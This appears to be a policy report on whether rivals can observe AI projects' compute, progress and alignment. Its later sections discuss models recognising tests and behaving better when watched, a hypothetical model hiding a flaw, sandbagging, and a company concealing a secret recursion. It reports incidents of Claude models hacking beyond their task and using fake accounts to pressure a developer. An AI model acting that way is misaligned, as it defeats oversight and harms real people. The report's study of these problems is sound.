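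The number of candidate sites grows at the same time. The table combines the cooling comparison with 2023 estimates of the number of data centres worldwide, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Usual cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or water-cooled chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
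| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small units with outdoor condensers | 10,000 to 30,000 |

These counts cover only buildings that somebody has identified as data centres. An observer looking for a secret cluster of 100 chips would also have to consider the millions of ordinary businesses, in the United States alone, that run refrigeration or other equipment all night.

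The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed every one below, but only four were below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW), and one of those was a small university cluster. A method that found half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the boundary could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the classifier's rate of false alarms, and a high detection rate is of little use unless that rate is low, because a classifier that labelled every building a data centre would also find every data centre.

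Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The smallest site that can be found could also be larger than their figure. The Federation of American Scientists report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and still expresses doubt that an analyst could find them without a lead. Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right building is easier than searching a country for it.

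### Deliberate concealment

All of this assumes that no project is trying to hide. To avoid notice, a project can generate its own electricity, disconnect its training network from the outside world and damp the vibrations of its machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think concealing one at the upper end would be difficult. They stress that this range is uncertain. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, since a large site needs staff who could report it.

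One estimate of the largest possible hidden cluster comes from the sales records. Of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to an owner, many probably belong to companies that researchers could identify with more work. That leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, and a secret cluster should be no bigger than that. However, this limit holds only if the hidden chips have no known owner. A government could take over chips that a domestic company had bought openly and move them to a secret site. Those chips would still count as traced because the purchase would appear in the records.

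The upper limit on hidden computing power also rises as the industry grows. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the same share of chips remains uncounted, a million uncounted chips this year becomes more than three million next year.

An agreement would reduce the number of unmonitored chips but not eliminate them. A member of the MIRI team behind the draft treaty expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents in total would still escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. States might hide chips before they sign, or somebody might buy up gaming chips and adapt them for AI, though observers would have a good chance of noticing the latter. The author expects the hidden stock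 to shrink as chips wear out, because the treaty would cut off replacements. Half a million H100-equivalents at one site would draw around 500 MW, which would be very hard to conceal, so a project would probably have to spread them over many buildings.

### What hidden chips could train

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on what it could train, and how soon. The time a training run takes is

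time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved).

Suppose each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a training run achieves 40% of it. Then 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about three days. They reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days and 10^27, the limit in the most permissive proposals, in almost eight years.

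| H100s in the cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

These times may be overestimates. The peak of 10^15 applies to 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is almost twice as high. A run that achieved the same share of that higher peak would finish in about half the time.

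Satellite images would do little to help enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, with cooling equipment like a supermarket's, would exceed that limit in a month. Most buildings that could house such a cluster look ordinary, so enforcing the limit would require tracking chips from the factory or recruiting people inside the project.

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police from outside. A project with 10,000 hidden chips would have to stay secret for about eight years to reach it, or four with 8-bit arithmetic. To finish within a year, it would need about 80,000 chips, or 40,000 with 8-bit arithmetic. Clusters that large are easier to spot, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of that size. MIRI's upper guess of half a million chips is more worrying, because that many could pass 10^27 FLOP in about two months if their owner could make them work together.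 Training methods that need less communication between sites would make this easier. If governments lower the limit to keep up with more efficient training, observers will have to look for smaller buildings.

### What satellite images revealed at Horinger

Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn about a rival's large site. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines three groups of almost identical three-storey buildings there. The northern group had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Excluding it left four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

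Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One picture showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" caused by the movement of the fans. Three of the buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, they supported about 170 MW of computing equipment, after accounting for a report that only 76% of the server racks in the area were in use.

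Cottier and Bye estimated what was in the racks from the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The interval is wide, but even its upper end is only 13% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world by that measure. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the central estimate for Horinger is about 7% of that. On the earlier assumptions, a run using every chip would take about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP at Horinger and less than a month at Colossus 2.

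The images also showed the construction well before the first building was in use. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and the building was running by June 2025, about twenty months later. Epoch AI expects another building, which was under construction in August 2026, to open in early 2028 and bring the campus to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A rival government would therefore have well over a year to decide how to respond to an expansion like this.

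But Horinger was built openly. An official ceremony marked the start of construction, the local government announced that one of the buildings was complete, and Huawei's own documents described the servers. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Their findings are good evidence about China's publicly known capacity, but much weaker evidence about anything the Chinese government might have built in secret.

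### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of the chips at Horinger would not show what Huawei or its customers were using them for. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves a diverse set of users, and its servers are suited both to training large models and to running finished ones. Analysts can sometimes work out from pictures taken before the roof goes on how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but they cannot see what the computers do afterward.

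It is also hard to tell how much compute a project uses at companies that publish a lot about themselves. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers, and products such as search and advertising. Meta also needs a lot of compute for the large AI models that choose what its users see. Cloud companies rent whole data centres to AI developers under agreements that are often secret, so an observer may not know which developer is using a building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, but the totals combine research, training and running finished models.

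A government has an advantage over these researchers when the chips are on its own territory, because it can require cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk argues that without such a rule, the United States cannot know how Chinese companies use the computing power they rent from American firms.

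## Can outsiders tell how advanced a project is, and in time?

An observer who has found a project's chips still has to work out what the developers have built with them, and how soon they might build something dangerous. The evidence comes from the models developers release, the papers they publish, the people they hire, and whatever insiders and spies pass on.

### Released models

Released models are the easiest evidence to study, because anyone can run standard tests on them and compare the scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such tests to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months in 2025. It has since measured a smaller gap. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap also gives a rough idea of how far behind China is.

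A released model shows only the least that its developer can do. Developers have a working model, which their own researchers can use, before they have finished testing it and building safeguards. Outsiders knew about OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos because the companies told them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had yet to release, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too powerful for general release, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

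The gap between public and internal models could widen. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but predicts that this will change once AI can do most AI research. A company might then gain more by using its best model to develop the next one than by selling it. Releasing the model would also alert rivals, attract thieves and perhaps prompt the government to intervene. Outsiders would therefore learn less from released models about how advanced a project was, at the time they most needed to know.

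### Papers, hiring and spies

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a project when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. His inference worked because physicists normally published such results. The leading American AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders would learn little if they published slightly less. It would be more noticeable if DeepSeek, which has described its training in detail, stopped publishing.

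Hiring is another clue, because few people can do this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of relevant researchers at thousands or tens of thousands. An intelligence service could monitor these researchers and search financial records for signs of recruitment or chip rental. Hiring will become a weaker clue as AI takes over more of the research, because companies will be able to copy a model instead of recruiting people.

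Spies and intercepted messages can reveal results that a company never publishes. Scher, who examines how governments could enforce a ban on some AI research, considers traditional intelligence work and whistleblowers the most promising ways to find a covert project. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, a total of more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

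But as the Forum post points out, the public hears so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might dismiss an insider's warning about runaway AI research as more hype. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model doing research or a lot of internal correspondence. An intelligence service would want similar proof from an informant, and would also have to consider whether the rival had planted the story.

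### Arnold's four objections

MAIM requires the United States and China to follow each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to expect them to do it badly.

Outsiders may watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are relatively visible, but a better algorithm, a new network design or a way of learning from less data could matter as much. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a powerful new design.

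Progress may also be too fast for outsiders to track. Arnold expects it to come in spurts, so a state that suspected a rival of nearing a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. Research is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models in 2025, each decentralised to some degree, and several more in allied European countries. The MAIM paper suggests that AI could help with verification once development can be less centralised, but Arnold replies that the tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

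Arnold's last objection is that spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who copies a rival's training method to assess its progress has also stolen the method, and the rival cannot tell which was the purpose. The rival may respond by tightening secrecy or spreading false information that understates its progress, which would make the next assessment harder. He adds that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War.

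Dispersal seems the least serious of these problems while frontier training still needs enormous clusters, because few organisations can afford them. A reader of the Forum post similarly argued that governments would know whom to watch if only one or two companies could start an intelligence explosion. The objection that observers will watch the wrong things is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This may show that MAIM doesn't cause the problem, but in arguing it they also concede that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early or by mistake.

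### What was known about DeepSeek

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. The company said R1 compared well with the leading Western models on important tests and had cost a fraction as much to develop. FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) took its title from how Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, described the release. A week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

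Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 surprised them. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned the officials what DeepSeek had achieved or what it meant. The article acknowledges that much of the agencies' work is classified, so outsiders do not know how much the agencies had found out.

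Much about DeepSeek was public, though. Chinese media had profiled the company since its founding in 2023 and reported that it was pursuing AGI. Its home city, Hangzhou, had China's largest programme of vouchers for computing power, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company's capabilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. In December DeepSeek released V3, R1's predecessor, with a technical paper. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* had read the paper and, right after New Year, described the company's unusual position, including its own data centre and its freedom from commercial pressure.

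R1's method did not surprise everyone either. A former OpenAI employee told ChinaTalk that it was familiar from o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which also relied on fairly plain reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had told senior American officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI made that estimate without being able to see its competitors' work.

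The evidence suggests that officials overlooked or misread available information more than they lacked it. This is little reassurance, because DeepSeek was publishing its work, and a developer trying to hide its project would have left them much less to read.

Whether R1 proves Arnold's point about chips is less clear. In June 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Officials in Washington increasingly suspected that the company's capabilities had been exaggerated and depended heavily on American technology. Better tracking would have reduced the surprise if DeepSeek had more chips than outsiders thought, but even a perfect count would have misled them if the company's own account was accurate. Five months after R1's release, with the model in public use, officials were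 still revising their view of how DeepSeek had built it.

### Why research is harder to find than data centres

A better algorithm usually starts as an idea and some small experiments. Scher therefore expects AI research to be harder to detect than past programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

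The best evidence on how little computing power algorithmic innovation can require comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing the inventors' experiments had needed. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

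Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and Scher expects researchers to become easier to detect when they need bigger clusters to test their ideas at scale. The experiments are also growing, and if past trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still too few to stand out in satellite pictures.

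Once AI can do the research, a covert project will need only compute and a copy of a sufficiently capable model.

### How quickly a capability can appear

AISI's tests of cyberattack skills show how soon an assessment can go out of date. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs a model to break into them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it.

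| Results published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
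| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, whereas none of its successors' attempts failed.

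A test that records only success or failure gives no warning of such a jump, but counting completed steps gives some. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. An analyst who followed these averages could have seen that a full takeover was getting closer.

Forecasting the date is harder. AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would multiply by 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second. Newer models then surpassed the projections again.

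The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes attack skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy, so an observer might not find a cyberweapons programme behind these gains. AISI was able to test Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from general release, but a hostile government would have to steal such a model or wait for somebody else to publish test results.

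### How much warning would there be?

How quickly outsiders must detect a project depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say that David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, thinks it could take days to weeks. Abecassis gives no figure in the critique, but he writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "fast takeoff" lasts minutes, hours or days.

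According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, China would probably notice an American recursion if it took months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, especially as automated research expands in the early stages. IAPS accepts that an algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but would find this surprising because AI progress has been fairly steady. The cyber results weaken this argument somewhat, because a particular ability can arrive within one generation of models even when progress is steady on average.

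Part of the disagreement comes from treating the length of the recursion as the warning time. An observer actually has

warning time = length of recursion − time to detect it − time to decide and act.

American officials were still revising their assessment of DeepSeek five months after R1's release. If they took as long to recognise a hidden recursion, they would have one month left to decide and act if the recursion took six months, and more than a year and a half if it took two years. A recursion that takes "months to years" could therefore leave them far too little time or plenty. If it took only weeks, a government would have to act on earlier signs, such as AI doing a growing share of the research. Those signs also appear at companies that never start a recursion.

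### What a secret recursion would show

Outsiders might not see much of a recursion if a company kept it secret. According to the Forum post, the company would build most of its data centres beforehand, and centres that serve customers look very similar to those that run AI researchers. It could move employees to other teams instead of dismissing them, so that no exodus would attract attention. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could monitor everything these workers produced and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch its remaining staff for attempts to blow the whistle. If it did not release the resulting models, nobody outside could test them.

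Some signs of an intelligence explosion would be harder for a company to hide. The post's author guesses, very roughly, that one would cost $10–100 billion, and investors or a government would want to know what they were paying for. The computers would use a lot of electricity, and the company might still need customers to help train its models. Foreign intelligence services might also find out. Given these objections, the author considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but still plausible.

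Outsiders might also notice that a company had far more computing power than its public products needed, but only if they knew how many people used the products and how much computing each request took. The company could also serve its customers with small, efficient models to free more chips for research. If anyone asked why it had stopped releasing its best models, it could say that the latest one kept cheating on its tasks and needed more work.

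## Why is alignment harder to observe than scale?

An observer can roughly estimate how large and advanced an AI project is from its chips, buildings, hiring and released models, but these reveal much less about whether its AI system is aligned. Secrecy is only part of the reason. Outsiders can estimate a project's computing power from satellite pictures, but even a developer with full access to its own model has no comparable way to measure alignment.

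### A quantity and a disposition

A project's scale is a physical fact about the present, and anyone who finds its chips can count them. The count can also be expressed in a widely understood unit. Epoch AI gave its range for Horinger in H100-equivalents, so a sceptic could dispute the range while knowing exactly what it referred to, and better images would narrow it.

Alignment is a disposition, like the brittleness of a glass. A glass is brittle if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, whether an AI system is aligned depends partly on what it would do in situations that have not arisen, such as running a laboratory without supervision. A glass manufacturer can test for brittleness by breaking a few glasses from each batch. An AI developer can test as many copies of its model as it likes, but it cannot safely give one of them real power over the world to see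 what happens.

Even small changes in the situation can affect a model's behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on a fictional story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved less often when that AI was named Claude than when it had another name, chosen at random. A tester who used only the name Claude would have overestimated how well the model behaves.

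A system can also behave well for different underlying reasons. It might, for example, give honest answers only because they earn reward. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately produced a related effect. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a text that sets out how a model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. An observer who knew every detail of the alignment training therefore could not tell from that alone which values a model had acquired.

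Alignment is harder to observe than scale because a capable misaligned system has a reason to behave differently when it is being tested, whereas chips do not change when inspected. If the system understands that its developer will retrain or withdraw a model that fails a test, passing helps it pursue its aims, whatever they are. A weak model may not understand this, or may be too clumsy to act on it, so the models that most need testing are also the best able to defeat the tests.

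Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading laboratories consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank.

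### Two projects with the same results

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model on 100,000 H100s for 290 days, using about 10^27 FLOP. On an honesty test, each model admits its mistakes 99% of the time. Alder's model does so because it aims to keep people informed, and Birch's because the graders in training usually caught hidden mistakes and penalised them.

Both companies now ask their models to write and check the code for the next generation of models, and that code is too long for any employee to review. Alder's model finds a serious flaw in its own work and reports it, while Birch's model finds the same flaw and hides it because nobody is likely to notice.

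Before that day, a satellite analyst would have counted the same number of chips at both companies, and an evaluator would have given them the same score. An observer who treated them the same way would have either stopped one company needlessly or missed the threat from the other. To tell them apart, the observer needed a test in which Birch's model behaved as it would if nobody were checking its work, rather than more accurate satellite images.

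### What a good score is worth

Such tests are becoming harder to build because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. On December 2, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of cases in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeats this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

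A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion changes the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

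A small experiment on Fable 5.2, which shares a safety report with Mythos 5.2, suggests how large the effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an evaluator who announced the test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task almost fivefold.

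A short calculation shows what this can do to the meaning of a score. Suppose that an aligned model always passes a test. A misaligned model passes whenever it recognises the test, which happens with probability r, and otherwise fails with probability f. Then

P(pass, given misalignment) = r + (1 − r)(1 − f).

The table takes f to be 80% and assumes that the evaluator began by thinking the model 20% likely to be misaligned.

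| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | How often it passes | Evaluator's estimate of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| never | 20% | 5% |
| half the time | 60% | 13% |
| 96% of the time | 97% | 19% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned almost nothing. That row is a worst case, because Mythos 5.2's 96% includes cases where the model only wondered whether it was being tested. If the model recognizes each test by chance, independently of the others, repetition helps a lot, and a hundred passes would lower the estimate in the last row to about 1%. But if all hundred tests contain the same giveaway, the evaluator learns nothing from the later ones.

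The British institute and Anthropic have disagreed over a real case of this kind. Both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after an incident in July 2026, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. A foreign government relying on the published results is even less able to determine what an improved score means than these two organisations, which have privileged access.

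### How far does alignment training carry over?

Observers might trust a good score more if developers could show that their training changes a model's character in general, not only its answers to familiar tests. The best evidence on this is mixed.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%.

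The researchers got the same improvement from a far smaller set of examples in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas and faced no temptation itself. This model also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

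Training on close copies of the test lowered the misalignment score on that test but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the method makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

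Kutasov and colleagues found that some alignment training does carry over, at least in the older and smaller models they used for most experiments. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalised badly and had to search for better ones.

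Good and bad training methods can produce the same score on an alignment test. A model might almost never resort to blackmail in a test because its developer taught it ethics or because the developer trained it for the test. An outsider would have to see the training data or run tests the developer had not anticipated to tell which.

### What developers know about their own models

Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's December findings. If developers could privately establish that their models were aligned, outsiders would only have to persuade them to share what they knew, or spy on them.

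Anthropic's own assessments have become less confident. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low.

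The August report argues that severe misalignment across many situations, unnoticed by Anthropic, is very unlikely. Its four arguments draw on the company's experience with earlier models, its attempts to create misalignment deliberately through hostile training, its knowledge of how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. Several modest arguments can make a strong case together if they are independent, but these may not be. Anthropic would have judged its earlier models with similar tests, and a model that recognizes one test may recognize others. The report lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

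Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

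METR's agreement is therefore reassuring only for now. If a model is safe because it cannot yet do great harm, each improvement in its abilities weakens the case for calling it safe. The reviewers based their verdict on capability, which is easier to test, because the evidence on alignment was not strong enough to support it.

METR's review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival government with only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was.

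### Scale can mislead too

Scale is arguably a poor guide as well. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a correct count of chips can still give a wrong idea of the danger. Capability matters more than chip counts, but it is also becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR could not produce a figure when it tried in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software without help.

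Improving efficiency is a good reason not to treat scale as a measure of danger, but scale is still much easier to observe than alignment. An observer can roughly correct for efficiency. Suppose it improves by a factor of between two and four each year. After two years, a given number of chips could do the work that 4 to 16 times as many did before, so the observer's estimate would be uncertain by a factor of four. That is a large error, but the observer knows how large it is, whereas nobody can put limits of this kind on a model's alignment.

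The objection is stronger when applied to capability. Success at a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked the right tools or held back on purpose. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. So evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous has some of the same weaknesses as evidence that it would not.

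### Small failures before large ones

Misalignment may also become visible early. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so before they were powerful enough to get away with it. Another example came the same month, when the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

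In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. Test awareness made the behaviour worse here, because a model that believes everything is simulated may be more willing to do damage. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thinks the people involved are simulated.

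Such failures are informative because a system that was successfully hiding its aims would not produce them. For present models, they considerably weaken the case for pessimism, because an observer who hears of an attack like this learns something about the project. The absence of failures is much less informative. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong as those 43 runs, a single run would look clean 79% of the time, and ten runs in a row would all look clean about 10% of the time, so a developer that ran few tests could honestly report that it had seen no failures.

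Even a developer that searches hard for failures can overlook one for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which was discovered in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

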